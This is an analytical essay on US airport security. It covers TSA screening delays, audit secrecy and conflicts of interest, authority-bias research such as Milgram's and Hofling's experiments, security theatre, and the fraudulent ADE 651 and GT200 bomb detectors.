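A fix that slows screening delays passengers right away. The TSA screened more than 906 million passengers in 2025, including a record 3.1 million passengers and crew on 30 November, according to the airline industry's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026). At that annual volume, ten extra seconds of screening per passenger would add up to about 2.5 million hours a year.

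An extra check delays passengers much more at busy times because of queues. In a simple queue model, where people arrive at random and screening times vary at random, the average time from joining the queue to leaving the checkpoint is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of people a lane can handle per hour and λ is the number who arrive per hour. If a lane can handle 150 people an hour and 135 arrive, the average is four minutes. If an extra check cuts the lane's capacity to 140, each passenger takes less than two seconds longer to screen, but the average time triples to 12 minutes. Real checkpoints can open more lanes, but only if they have enough officers.

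Restoring the rule that passengers remove their shoes in March 2026 would have lengthened queues that were already the longest in the TSA's history. During a government shutdown that left officers unpaid, the share who failed to come to work rose from 4 to 11 percent, and some passengers waited more than four and a half hours. McNeill gave these figures at a House hearing, according to the *Hearing Report* (2026) from AAAE, an association of airport executives. She also said the TSA needed four to six months to hire and train a new officer.

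At a Senate hearing in July, David Cummins, the nominee to lead the TSA, rejected the idea of a trade-off between security and convenience (AAAE, *Hearing Report*, 2026). Better machines may eventually remove that trade-off, since a scanner that could check shoes would let passengers keep them on. Until the TSA has enough of those machines, it has to choose between a slower check and a weaker one.

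Managers get the same lopsided feedback as officers at an X-ray screen, because passengers complain about a long queue the same day but nobody complains about a weapon that nobody noticed. The shoes-on policy made this worse because it was popular. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that it was seen as Noem's most popular initiative, according to The Daily Beast. DHS could reasonably have decided to accept the extra risk, but it should have said so in the formal response to the audit. The TSA had still not sent that response in early April 2026, two months after the deadline.

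### Managers who test themselves

A weakness also stays unfixed if the tests never reveal it. For years, the TSA measured its screeners largely through tests that airport staff ran on their own colleagues. The official in charge of each airport answered for the results and also controlled much of the testing. That official had a reason to avoid low scores, which led to awkward questions from headquarters and to remedial training that took officers away from a busy checkpoint.

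When local managers run the tests, scores can be misleadingly high without anyone cheating if screeners recognise the tester or the bag. Headquarters then sees a good score and has no reason to order changes. In 2018 the tests moved from local managers to the Inspection office, but that office is also part of the TSA.

The 2025 audit avoided this problem because an independent office ran the tests. But a conflict of interest arose later, at a higher level, because Noem decided who could read the finding, which called into question a policy she had introduced.

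A Secretary of Homeland Security may stop an audit on national security grounds, but must give the Inspector General written reasons, and the Inspector General must then inform the president and Congress. Inspector General Cuffari wrote on 2 March that no secretary had ever sent him such a notice. Instead of stopping the audit, Secretary Noem had restricted who could read a finding, which had much the same effect without the notice. According to his letter, she had also recently asked for a list of all his open cases so that she could consider ending some.

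### What the TSA changed after 2015

The TSA sometimes acts on bad results, and it responded much faster to the 2015 tests than it did to results ten years later. Johnson ordered changes as soon as he heard the first findings. Good Morning America reported that the agency opened a training academy for its officers and changed procedures to shorten queues. It also brought in outside testers and tried having passengers take large electronics out of their bags.

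These measures probably helped a little, if the 2017 results were in fact better than those of 2015. Training and procedures were the quickest things to change. Equipment weaknesses take longer to fix, which may partly explain the slow progress on the eight recommendations of 2017.

The shoe problem was different because the TSA could have restored the old rule within days, without new equipment, while it worked on a better solution. Cost and technical difficulty are therefore weak explanations for the delay. Restoring the rule in 2025 would have required Noem to withdraw a popular policy of her own, which none of the changes reported after the 2015 tests had required of Johnson.

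## Does authority bias explain why people accept the checks?

Americans kept flying after they learned from the news in June 2015 that screeners had missed 67 of 70 test items. This doesn't necessarily show authority bias, which would mean that passengers assume the agency is competent because a uniformed officer tells them to empty their pockets. They may follow the agency's instructions without trusting it, or they may have good reasons to trust it.

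### Obeying, believing and trusting too much

Authority bias means trusting an authority more than its record justifies. Passengers who take off a belt because an officer asks are only obeying an order, and people often obey rules they consider pointless. Believing that the body scanner would find a bomb because the TSA says so does involve trust, but that is not in itself a bias, since most of what people know about medicines or bridges also comes from taking a specialist's word.

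An endorsement deserves less weight the more often the authority also endorses things that don't work. Suppose an agency vouches for 95 percent of the systems that work and 80 percent of those that don't. Someone who thinks a new scanner has a 50 percent chance of working should raise that estimate only to 54 percent when the agency vouches for it (0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and 0.80). If the person jumps to 80 percent, the extra 26 points are authority bias. If the agency vouched for only 5 percent of the systems that don't work, the right estimate would be 95 percent, and a person who said 80 would be trusting the agency too little.

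To demonstrate authority bias, a researcher therefore has to show that people trust or obey an authority more than is justified. Most of the famous experiments on authority measured only obedience.

### Who pressed the last switch?

The best known of these is the experiment that Milgram (1963) described in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. Forty men from around New Haven came to Yale University for what they thought was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The teacher was told to give the learner, who sat in the next room, an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but at 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to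 "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Twenty-six of the 40 men pressed the last switch, and the other 14 refused to continue at some point after the 300-volt shock. Fourteen Yale students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about 1 percent of people would go to the end. Many of the men were visibly distressed, sweating, trembling and digging their fingernails into their flesh.

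Milgram also ran more than 20 variations, and the results differed widely. Macmillan's textbook table *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions* lists full obedience at 40 percent when the learner was in the same room and 47.5 percent when the experiment took place in an office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut. The Bridgeport version comes closest to testing whether people obey a prestigious institution more readily than an obscure one. Perhaps they do, but if each version had 40 volunteers, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 65 and 47.5 percent about one time in nine.

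Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the full procedure. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a milder version that stops at the tenth switch, 150 volts. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) used a similar procedure with 80 people in Poland. Of the 40 in Milgram's usual role, 36 pressed all ten switches, compared with 31 of the 40 who first taught the learner the material. That difference could be chance. People evidently still obey in this setting, though a test that stops at 150 volts can't show how many would have gone on to 450.

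One explanation Grzyb and Dolinski discuss is that people dread open confrontation, and this seems to fit airports well. In the variations where volunteers could stop without a clash with the experimenter, an average of 11 percent went to the end, compared with 55 percent where stopping meant a clash. Refusing a search at an airport means confronting an officer in front of an impatient queue, so even a passenger with no faith in the search has a reason to comply.

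### Did Milgram's volunteers obey blindly?

Milgram wrote that nearly all the men believed the shocks were real. They rated the last few shocks an average of 13.4 on a 14-point scale of painfulness. But in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) re-examined an unpublished analysis from Milgram's archives by his assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. The data came from 656 questionnaires, according to Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*. Overall, 56 percent of the volunteers refused to continue at some point, and believers were two and a half times as likely to refuse as those with doubts.

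These doubts matter for authority bias because a volunteer who reasoned that Yale would never let him electrocute a stranger was trusting an authority, and he was right. Some of the doubts may have been excuses. The volunteers filled in the questionnaires after the experiment, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had good reason to say that the shocks had never seemed real. Disbelief is also hard to reconcile with the volunteers' sweating and trembling.

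Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, also object to the idea of blind obedience, arguing that people gave the shocks because they identified with the experimenter's cause of advancing science. Volunteers tended to continue when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they had no choice. Grzyb and Dolinski suggest instead that volunteers refused because this order broke the experimenter's promise that they could leave at any time.

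Later evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues gave people an online task modelled on Milgram's and described it as either neuroscience or social science. People who thought they were helping neuroscience completed more of the task in two studies but not in a third. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that Milgram's team had recorded straight after the sessions. According to *The Psychologist*, they found little sign of devotion to science, and most volunteers doubted that anyone had come to serious harm.

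Recordings of the sessions also count against the theory. In *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, Petrova (2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analysed 136 of them. The rules of the memory test required a sequence of five steps for each shock, such as reading out a question and announcing the voltage. Fully obedient volunteers broke the rules at least once in an average of 48 percent of these sequences, for example by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming. Volunteers who later refused to continue had done so in 31 percent. People devoted to science would presumably have followed the rules more carefully, although stress can make devoted people careless too.

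Haslam and Reicher's idea may suit airport passengers better than it suits Milgram's volunteers. Passengers want the plane to arrive safely, so they share the purpose of the checks. The officer asks them to put up with a small inconvenience, whereas Milgram's volunteers were asked to hurt a stranger. Passengers can cooperate willingly without overrating the TSA.

### Uniforms and doctors

An airport officer's uniform may add to the pressure to comply. In Bickman's *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974), an experimenter dressed as a guard, a milkman or a civilian and asked people in the street to pick up a paper bag, give a stranger a dime or move away from a bus stop. People complied more with the guard. Coglode's *We have a strong tendency to comply with those in charge*, a short summary that calls the guard a police officer, reports that 89 percent of people helped the stranger when the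 guard asked and 33 percent when the civilian did.

Fear of punishment probably doesn't explain this, because in a second experiment the guard was just as effective when he wasn't watching. Yet college students who filled in questionnaires did not rate the guard as more powerful or legitimate than the milkman or the civilian, so people may respond to a uniform more than they realise. A guard knows no better than anyone else whether a stranger deserves a dime, so obeying him looks more like authority bias than Milgram's results do, but a mistake cost people only ten cents.

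In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues, a caller who claimed to be a doctor telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, twice the daily maximum on the label. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the nurses went to give the drug, which was actually a sugar pill, and an observer stopped them. About half of the 21 said afterwards that they had not noticed the overdose. The rest had noticed it but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe.

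The nurses who failed to notice the overdose made a checking error, but those who noticed it and went ahead trusted a stranger's word over the printed label, which is authority bias in the strict sense. The result depended heavily on the circumstances, however. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses using the name of a real doctor and asked for an overdose of a familiar drug, Valium. These nurses could consult colleagues, and only two prepared the dose. Because three conditions changed at once, nobody can say which mattered most, but people seem to defer less when they can judge for themselves.

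Passengers are more like Hofling's nurses. They know little about how often a body scanner fails, and the people around them in the queue know no more. Because test results are secret, passengers also have no equivalent of the drug label to check.

### Does deference make checks fail?

Airport workers might also defer to anyone who looks as if they belong there. From December 1998 to April 1999, the Transportation Department's Inspector General had testers try to enter secure areas at eight large US airports. They succeeded in 117 of 173 attempts, or 68 percent, and many then boarded aircraft. In 12 cases a tester was sitting on a plane and ready for departure when the test ended. Employees would have prevented most of the boardings if they had taken the prescribed steps, such as making sure doors closed behind them or challenging people who followed them in.

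The FAA then ran its own tests and at first called the results "strikingly" different. It had counted how often testers stayed on an aircraft for at least three minutes without a challenge. The Inspector General looked at how often they had got into secure areas and found a similar rate:

| Dates | Tester | Airports | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 to April 1999 | Inspector General | 8 | 68% |
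| Spring 1999 | FAA | 79 | 56% |
| December 1999 and January 2000 | FAA | 10 | 40% |
| February and March 2000 | FAA | 83 | 31% |

Employees may fail to challenge a stranger out of deference, but they might also be in a hurry, feel embarrassed or think that security is someone else's job. The tests can't separate these causes, because the Inspector General did not compare testers who looked important with testers who didn't. A test of deference would send the same people to the same doors, sometimes dressed as managers and sometimes as lost passengers, and compare how often employees challenged them in each outfit.

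The fall from 68 to 31 percent also doesn't show whether employees had been careless or deferential. The Inspector General attributed it to repeated testing and corrections such as posting guards at doors. Careless employees would improve under those measures, but so would employees who had deferred to strangers until a higher authority told them to stop. The FAA also tested different airports each time.

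Screening sometimes failed because staff deferred too little to the machines or the rules. In FAA tests of checked baggage scanners, most failures happened because the machine raised an alarm and the operator cleared the bag without searching it. Screeners at Newark skipped required steps in 2006. Staff might have prevented many of these misses by searching every bag that set off an alarm and following every required step.

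Deference within a team could still cause other screening failures. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study in which a senior doctor gave a wrong drug order to 48 medical teams in a simulated emergency, and 24 of the teams followed it. An officer who sees a supervisor clear an alarm too quickly is in much the same position. None of the TSA's root-cause categories covers an officer who recognized a mistake but didn't speak up.

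### What passengers think of the checks

If Americans trusted the TSA simply because it is an authority, they should trust it about as much as other authorities, and bad test results should make little difference. Polls suggest they are more discerning.

In July 2012, Gallup (2012) telephoned 1,014 adults. Fifty-four percent said the TSA was doing an excellent or good job, and 41 percent thought its screening was extremely or very effective at preventing terrorism on US planes. Schneier quoted both figures in *Poll*. Only 13 percent thought the screening was not too effective or not effective at all, according to SmarterTravel. Fliers rated the TSA slightly higher than non-fliers did, though Schneier had expected its admirers to be people who don't fly.

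The answers were much worse in June 2015, the month of the leak. According to YouGov's *Many lack confidence in the TSA's ability to catch terrorists*, 12 percent of air travellers called screening extremely or very effective, and 36 percent called it not too effective or not effective at all. Among all Americans, 5 percent were very confident that the TSA would catch a terrorist, 38 percent were somewhat confident, and 45 percent had little or no confidence.

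The real decline was probably smaller than the drop from 41 to 12 percent suggests. Gallup interviewed people by telephone, while YouGov polls online, and people tend to give more favorable answers to a live interviewer. Gallup (2015) also found a smaller decline on a broader question. The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in the government's ability to protect them from terrorism fell from 75 percent in 2012 to 67 percent in June 2015. The 2015 figure was the lowest since the series began in 2001, but Gallup thought a general loss of confidence in government might explain part of the drop.

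Frequent flyers had doubts well before the leak. Security Magazine reported that in a 2015 survey for a business travel magazine, 71.9 percent said screening was not too effective or not effective at all, up from 67 percent in 2014 and 65.5 percent in 2013. Frequent flyers presumably have more reason than most people to resent the queues, so they don't represent the public, but going through many checkpoints had not convinced most of them that screening works.

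YouGov also found that confidence varied widely between authorities. While 5 percent were very confident in the TSA, 28 percent had a great deal of confidence in the FAA and 40 percent in air traffic controllers, who work for the FAA. A general habit of deferring to officials would not produce such large differences. Yet 58 percent of Americans considered airport screening necessary. Some of them must have been among the 45 percent who doubted that the TSA would catch a terrorist, because the two figures add up to more than 100 percent.

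None of these polls can show what the shoes-on policy or the 2025 audit did to public trust, since both came a decade later.

### Why doubters join the queue

The simplest reason to accept a search is that refusing it means not flying. Even a passenger who considers the checks worthless would rather lose a few minutes than miss a holiday. This is enough to explain why the 36 percent of air travellers who thought screening ineffective went through it anyway, whereas overtrust can't explain their behaviour. Full queues are therefore very weak evidence of public approval.

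Authority bias doesn't explain why people tell pollsters that screening is necessary, since they can criticise the TSA in a poll without consequences. Dread may account for some of that support. A bomb on a plane is so frightening that people might still think a ten-minute check is worthwhile if it had a one in twenty chance of finding one, roughly the detection rate in the 2015 tests. People may also see thousands of safe landings as proof that screening works, although attacks are too rare for safe landings to prove much.

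Secrecy makes this mistake harder to correct. Someone who has never heard a miss rate and assumes that screeners find most bombs is badly informed rather than biased. Authority bias more plausibly explains why someone who knows about the 67 misses would still believe the TSA's reassurances without asking for newer results. Secrecy should make people a little more cautious, because an agency that publishes only good news gives them less reason to believe it.

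Familiarity probably matters too. Gallup pointed out that young adults in 2012 had done most of their flying when strict screening was already normal. People who have always emptied their pockets at an airport may never wonder whether it helps. The reaction to the end of shoe removal in 2025 suggests that travelers had put up with the rule without being attached to it. Convenience alone could explain why the change was popular, but so could deference, since people who had believed the TSA when it said shoes were dangerous might also believe the government when it said they no longer were.

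Trusting specialists is also often reasonable. Passengers can't inspect an engine or check a pilot's training, so they have to trust the people who do if they want to fly. But crashes are public and investigators publish the causes, so passengers eventually learn if their trust was misplaced. They get much less evidence of this kind about screening. Passengers have less confidence in the TSA than in air traffic controllers, which suggests that many of them take some account of this difference.

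Authority bias is therefore not needed to explain why passengers cooperate, and it is only one of several possible reasons some of them think highly of the checks. It might largely explain why people who knew about the 2015 results remained very confident, but no poll shows their reasons.

### An experiment that would isolate the bias

To measure authority bias directly, researchers would have to give participants the same evidence about a screening system and vary only who recommends it. They could tell everyone that a scanner had missed 30 of 100 test items and stopped 10 of 100 harmless bags. They would then tell one randomly chosen group that the TSA recommends the scanner, tell another that an unknown company does, and give a third no recommendation. Everyone would predict how many of the next 100 test items the scanner would miss, with a reward for accuracy.

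The researchers would also need to tell participants that whoever recommended the scanner had seen only the same figures. Otherwise participants could reasonably assume that the TSA knew more, perhaps from classified tests, and give its word extra weight. With this precaution, the recommendation adds no information about the miss rate, so if people predict 30 misses when the company recommends the scanner and 15 when the TSA does, the difference is authority bias. Some participants should see a record of 5 misses and others a record of 95, to check that people pay attention to the figures at all.

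The experiment would not be difficult or expensive. If the researchers also asked whether people would accept the scanner at their own airport, they would need about 390 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50 to 60 percent.

None of the obedience experiments gave volunteers a record of reliability to weigh against the authority's word. Milgram's Bridgeport version changed only the institution, and Birney and colleagues changed only the kind of science. Their results can show that the source of an instruction matters, but not how much influence it should have had.

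People asked what they would accept may not predict their own behavior correctly. When Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse the order. A better test would give passengers a real choice and let them fly whatever they chose. Passengers already have such a choice at some ID checks with face-matching cameras, where they may decline the photograph. The TSA could put up signs giving the system's error rate, add its own endorsement to the signs on randomly chosen days, and count how many people decline.

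## What is security theatre, and does it do any good?

After the September 11 attacks, National Guard soldiers stood in US airports with unloaded guns. They could have done little to stop a hijacker, though they may have persuaded some nervous people to fly. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls measures like this security theatre, a term he coined in *Beyond Fear* (2003). Popik's *Security Theater* quotes the original passage, which describes countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" and are "palliative at best".

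### Feeling secure and being secure

Schneier's starting point is that security is both a feeling and a fact, and that people can have one without the other. That allows four combinations:

| | Feels secure | Feels insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Is secure | A relaxed passenger on a safe flight | A new mother who fears that someone will abduct her baby from the hospital |
| Is not secure | A soldier who trusts a fake bomb detector | A driver at the same checkpoint who knows that the detector is fake |

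Theatre helps the mother, whose fear is exaggerated, and harms the soldier, who ought to be worried.

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a hospital that put electronic tags on babies' ankles. Strangers had abducted about 233 babies in the United States in 22 years, or one in every 375,000 births, so the tags could prevent very little. But they were cheap, and they calmed parents whenever a doctor took the baby away for a test. Schneier defended tamper-resistant seals on medicines in the same way. He also thought that stationing soldiers with unloaded guns in airports was "probably the right thing to do", though he still considered most security theatre a bad trade-off.

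Two years later he was less generous. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) again listed the unloaded guns as a bad example and argued that leaders should reassure people by staying calm themselves. He also thought that telling the public to report anything suspicious made people more afraid.

The effect of security theatre on safety depends on its audience. Reassuring mothers doesn't make a maternity ward less safe, because they don't guard it, but a guard who feels reassured may stop looking for threats.

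### When does a measure deserve the name?

Critics use the label "security theatre" for almost any airport rule they dislike. A fairer test is to ask what threat the measure addresses, whether it detects or blocks that threat in trials, and whether anything would change if it stopped. These questions show only whether a measure does anything. Schneier's *Beyond Fear* has a longer list that also covers costs and any new risks the measure creates, which helps to decide whether it is worth having.

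Schneier (2008) pointed out in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that attacks are too rare to show whether a measure works, so trials are necessary. A measure may work in trials but only duplicate another one, so it also helps to ask what would change if the measure stopped.

*Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007) reports that the TSA's own head, Kip Hawley, called its ban on cigarette lighters "security theater" when the agency decided in 2007 to allow most of them again, and that his choice of words delighted Schneier.

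A security measure can miss most threats without being theatre. The searches that found three of 70 test items in 2015 were bad security, but without them all 70 would have got through.

### A bomb detector descended from a golf-ball finder

The clearest case of theatre is a family of fake bomb detectors. According to Corruption Tracker's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam*, sellers in Britain adapted the Gopher, an American gadget for finding lost golf balls, and marketed it as the ADE 651, the GT200 and the Alpha 6. A similar device called Sniffex came from a Bulgarian inventor and a company in Texas. Each had a swivelling antenna that supposedly turned towards explosives.

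The antenna did turn, which made the fraud convincing. It moved so freely that a slight tilt of the hand could swing it, and people tilt their hands without realising when they expect to find something. This is the ideomotor effect, which may also explain Ouija boards. An operator who suspects a car will tend to see the antenna point at it.

A double-blind test separates a detector's performance from its operator's expectations by keeping the target's location from the operator and everyone with them. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) describes such a test, which two Mexican physicists ran for a court in 2011 after the army had used the GT200 as evidence against a man accused of drug dealing. Two army operators signed a statement that the conditions were suitable. One of them then put more than 1,600 amphetamine pills and four bullets in one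 of eight boxes while the other watched, and the GT200 found the right box in all four trials. For the next 20 trials, coin tosses decided the box and the searcher waited in another room. The GT200 found the right box three times.

Someone guessing at random would do at least that well nearly half the time. The operators blamed tiredness, a flight of stairs and marijuana fumes from an envelope. They swapped roles during the day and so learned the running score, which meant the test was not fully blind. But they could not use past results to predict where the next coin toss would put the pills.

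Other tests had similar results. In 2010 Thailand's science ministry found that the GT200 picked the right box four times out of 20, according to Reuters' *Government halts purchase of British-made bomb detector* (2010). When the US Navy tested Sniffex in 2005, the device was right 23 percent of the time, which the Navy considered no better than chance, according to Grabell and Case's *Irving-based firm's device, stock trades under scrutiny* (2007).

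| Test | Boxes | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT200, Mexico, operator knew the location | 8 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 of 4 |
| GT200, Mexico, operator did not know | 8 | 3 of 20 | 2.5 of 20 |
| GT200, Thailand, blind | 4 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The Navy had made its test easy. It used at least 20 pounds of explosive at no more than 25 feet, although the seller claimed Sniffex could find a tenth of a pound at 300 feet. At one point the operator walked around a building he knew contained TNT, and the antenna pointed at it. Meanwhile, two trucks carrying 1,000 pounds of explosives pulled up about 20 feet behind him, and the antenna did not react, according to the Navy report quoted in Sniffex Questions' *Does Sniffex Work* (2007).

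### Who kept buying and defending the wands?

In January 2007, more than a year after the Navy's test, a US special operations command in Hawaii bought eight Sniffex devices for about $48,000. Its spokeswoman told Grabell and Case that "we got ripped off", then withdrew the remark. The command would not say whether it had known about the test.

British officials had less excuse, because the Royal Engineers had tested an early version of the GT200 in 1999 and found it unreliable. Its seller, Gary Bolton, doctored letters to make it look as if the Engineers had recommended it. Home Office scientists found the device worthless in 2001. A warning went around Whitehall, the armed forces and the police, according to a press report that Sniffex Questions (2013) reposted. Yet members of the Royal Engineers showed Bolton's products at exhibitions and demonstrations in 2003 and 2004, and from 2005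 to 2009 the British embassy in Mexico let his company use its premises for sales pitches. Mexico bought more than 940 of the devices. The government later changed its procedures to make clear that exhibiting a product does not mean endorsing it, according to BBC News' *The story of the fake bomb detectors*.

Thailand's prime minister stopped new purchases after the failed test but let agencies keep the GT200s they had. In July 2012 the army chief, Prayuth Chan-ocha, was still telling the Bangkok Post that the device was effective and that other armed forces used it (Saiyasombut, 2012, *Thai army still uses fraudulent bomb-sniffing GT200 device*). Bomb squads in southern Thailand, however, had told US diplomats that "they never thought it worked, but they were ordered to use it", according to a leaked cable quoted by The Washington Times (2012).

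Iraq was the biggest customer for the ADE 651, spending nearly $60 million. In November 2009 a guard and a driver for The New York Times took two rifles through nine Baghdad checkpoints that used the device, and nobody found them. Truthdig's *Magic Bomb Wand Would Be Funny if It Didn't Kill People* quotes the story, which also reports that General Jihad al-Jabiri, head of the Interior Ministry's bomb squads, invited a reporter to try the wand on weapons in plain view in his office, and that it failed twice.

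After an inconclusive official inquiry in 2010, Iraq kept using the wands. They had been in use for nearly a decade when a 250-kilogram bomb in a minibus killed almost 300 people in Baghdad on 3 July 2016. The minibus had probably passed at least half a dozen checkpoints, most of which likely had wands, according to AP's *Iraq finally bans fake bomb detectors after July 3 blast* (2016). The prime minister then banned the devices, though some soldiers were still using them about two weeks later. At most checkpoints, soldiers now waved cars through, occasionally checking papers or looking inside.

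Airport guards used the wands too. *This Fake Bomb Detector Is Blamed for Hundreds of Deaths* (The Intercept, 2015) gives a first-hand account of one at a vehicle checkpoint outside Karachi airport in 2014, a year after the man who sold the ADE 651 went to prison.

### How the sellers went to prison

That man was James McCormick, whose company sold more than 7,000 of the devices for between $2,500 and $30,000 each, though they cost less than $50 to make. When an employee questioned him, McCormick replied that the device did what it was designed to do: "It makes money." Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan in January 2010 after a BBC investigation, and in 2013 a London jury found that McCormick had known the devices did not work.

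The judge gave him the maximum sentence of ten years. In his sentencing remarks in *R -v- James McCormick*, Hone (2013) accepted that nobody could prove the device had caused a particular death, since Iraqi checkpoints also had other equipment. But he was satisfied that it had created a false sense of security and had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries. Bolton got seven years in 2013. Samuel Tree, who sold the Alpha 6, got three and a half years in 2014, and his wife Joan got community service.

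The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in a civil complaint (summarised in SEC, 2008) that the people behind Sniffex had pushed up the company's share price with 33 press releases, some containing false claims about tests, and then sold their stock in a $32 million fraud.

### Why did endorsements outweigh the tests?

Bribery is part of the answer. An Iraqi court convicted al-Jabiri of taking a bribe from the British manufacturers, and a US watchdog estimated that three-quarters of McCormick's revenue had gone on bribes. But many of the soldiers at the checkpoints believed in the wand without being bribed.

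Their experience could easily have misled them. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a checkpoint, 20 of them carry weapons, and the antenna points at 100 cars at random. On average, soldiers who search those 100 cars will find weapons in two and let the other 18 armed cars through without knowing it. They remember the two finds, and they can blame the 98 false alarms on perfume or gold fillings, as the Baghdad police did. The Mexican press reported hundreds of successful GT200 searches, but a device that pointed at random would also produce hundreds of finds if soldiers used it often enough.

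Blind tests remove this illusion, and they should have counted for far more than any general's opinion. If the GT200 had found the right box half the time, the chance of exactly three successes in 20 trials would have been about 0.1 percent, compared with 23 percent for a random pointer. The Mexican result is therefore about 210 times more likely if the device is useless than if it works half the time. An endorsement from the agency imagined earlier, which vouches for 95 percent of the systems that work and 80 percent of those that don't, is only about 1.2 times more likely if the device works. It would take about 31 such endorsements to offset this one test.

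Those 31 endorsements would also have to be independent. Prayuth defended the GT200 partly by saying that other forces used it, but if those forces had bought it because others did, their confidence was no further evidence that it worked. In Britain, the army's name helped to sell a device that army engineers had found unreliable.

Authority bias explains only some of this. The Thai bomb squads obeyed orders without believing in the device, and the US buyers may never have heard of the Navy's test. The stronger lesson is that a failed test has little effect unless somebody has the power and the motive to withdraw the device. In Thailand, the prime minister accepted the result but left the decision to the agencies that had bought the device.

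### Is behaviour detection theatre?

In 2007 the TSA launched a disputed nationwide programme, then called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques. Officers watched people at airports for 94 signs of stress, fear or deception, and sent those who showed enough of them for a pat-down and extra screening. The programme cost about $878 million from 2007 to 2012.

The threat was real, since an attacker might carry a weapon the machines would miss. But GAO reviewed the evidence in 2013 and found none that the behavioural signs could identify people who posed a risk to aviation. Research on lying suggests why, since people who judge by behaviour alone detect lies about as well as chance or slightly better. GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding. John Pistole, then head of the TSA, defended it as part of a shift from treating all passengers alike to concentrating on the riskier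 ones. That aim is sensible, but it requires a reliable way to identify those passengers.

By 2013 the programme had not led to any arrests for terrorism, but this proves little, because there may have been no terrorists to arrest. GAO had also found in 2010 that at least 16 people later involved in terrorism cases had passed through airports that used the programme. This is limited evidence against it, since someone on an ordinary trip may have had nothing to hide that day.

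Even if the officers had been good at spotting attackers, almost everyone they picked out would have been harmless. If one passenger in 10 million is an attacker, and officers pick out 90 percent of attackers and 1 percent of everyone else, only about one in 111,000 of the people they pick out will be an attacker. Someone must then find the weapon in a pat-down, the kind of search that failed in the 2015 tests.

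On this evidence, stopping the programme would probably have made little difference to safety. But "theatre" is still a poor name for it, because it can't have done much to reassure passengers. The signs were secret until a leak in 2015, and most passengers had no reason to notice that anyone was assessing them. The programme was an expensive and largely unproven search method. The TSA cut its funding after GAO's review and renamed it in 2016.

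### Is taking off shoes theatre?

Shoe removal was highly visible, and Schneier has long treated it as theatre. He argues that screening for the last plot only makes attackers change their tactics slightly. If a bomb would get through just as easily in a bag or under a shirt, checking shoes won't stop an attacker who knows that, but it might stop a less careful one who copies the last plot.

The shoe-removal rule addressed a known threat, because Richard Reid had carried a bomb in his shoes. No public trial has measured how often officers found explosives in shoes that went through the X-ray machine. But the 2025 audit reportedly found that some body scanners can't scan shoes, so ending the rule seems to have left a gap that X-raying them had covered. On this evidence, shoe removal was more than theatre, though it may have been poor value.

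### Price's reply to Schneier

On the TSA's 25th anniversary, Rahmanan put Schneier's case to Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation in Denver (*An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, 2026). Schneier said the improvements that mattered most after September 11 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who knew they had to fight back. He said removing shoes, scanning laptops separately, checking photo IDs and restricting liquids and small blades "doesn't make us any safer".

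Price answered that passengers may not realise a hijacking is under way, and that the next attackers might bring guns or explosives instead of knives. He is right that a locked cockpit does not protect against a bomb in the cabin. Schneier's list is also too sweeping. In a trial after the 2015 tests, the TSA had passengers take large electronics out of their bags, and officers found more of the test items. The rule may be unnecessary with newer scanners, but it helped with the older ones.

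Price accepts that "a little bit of theater" has benefits if there is a robust system behind it, and he believes there is. Little public evidence supports that belief. He cautions against judging today's checkpoints by old audits and wants newer tests, but the most important finding of the newest known audit is secret. The TSA defended itself by pointing to the thousands of prohibited items its officers find each year, but those totals don't measure how many they miss. Price also argues that screening deters attackers, which could be true even if it misses a lot.

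### Do visible checks reassure people?

The best argument for theatre is that frightened people make dangerous choices. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, accepted Schneier's definition but thought Schneier had neglected psychology, because many people would not have flown without the checkpoints. More of them would have died if they had driven long distances instead, since driving is far more dangerous than flying.

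This is plausible for the weeks after September 11, but the best-known estimate of how security affects travel suggests the opposite. Researchers at Cornell University calculated in 2007 that a tightening of airport security in late 2002 had reduced the number of air passengers by 6 percent. They estimated that 129 more people died on the roads in the last three months of that year as a result. The study was a statistical comparison, not an experiment. It also didn't measure fear, so passengers might have felt safer and still found flying too much trouble.

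Opinion polls suggest that any reassurance is modest. In June 2015, after more than a decade of strict and highly visible checks, very few Americans had much confidence in the TSA. The leak that month had probably shaken some people's trust, which suggests that theatre also stops working once people learn how little protection it provides. The American Civil Liberties Union has argued that people then feel less safe than before and lose faith in those responsible for protecting them.

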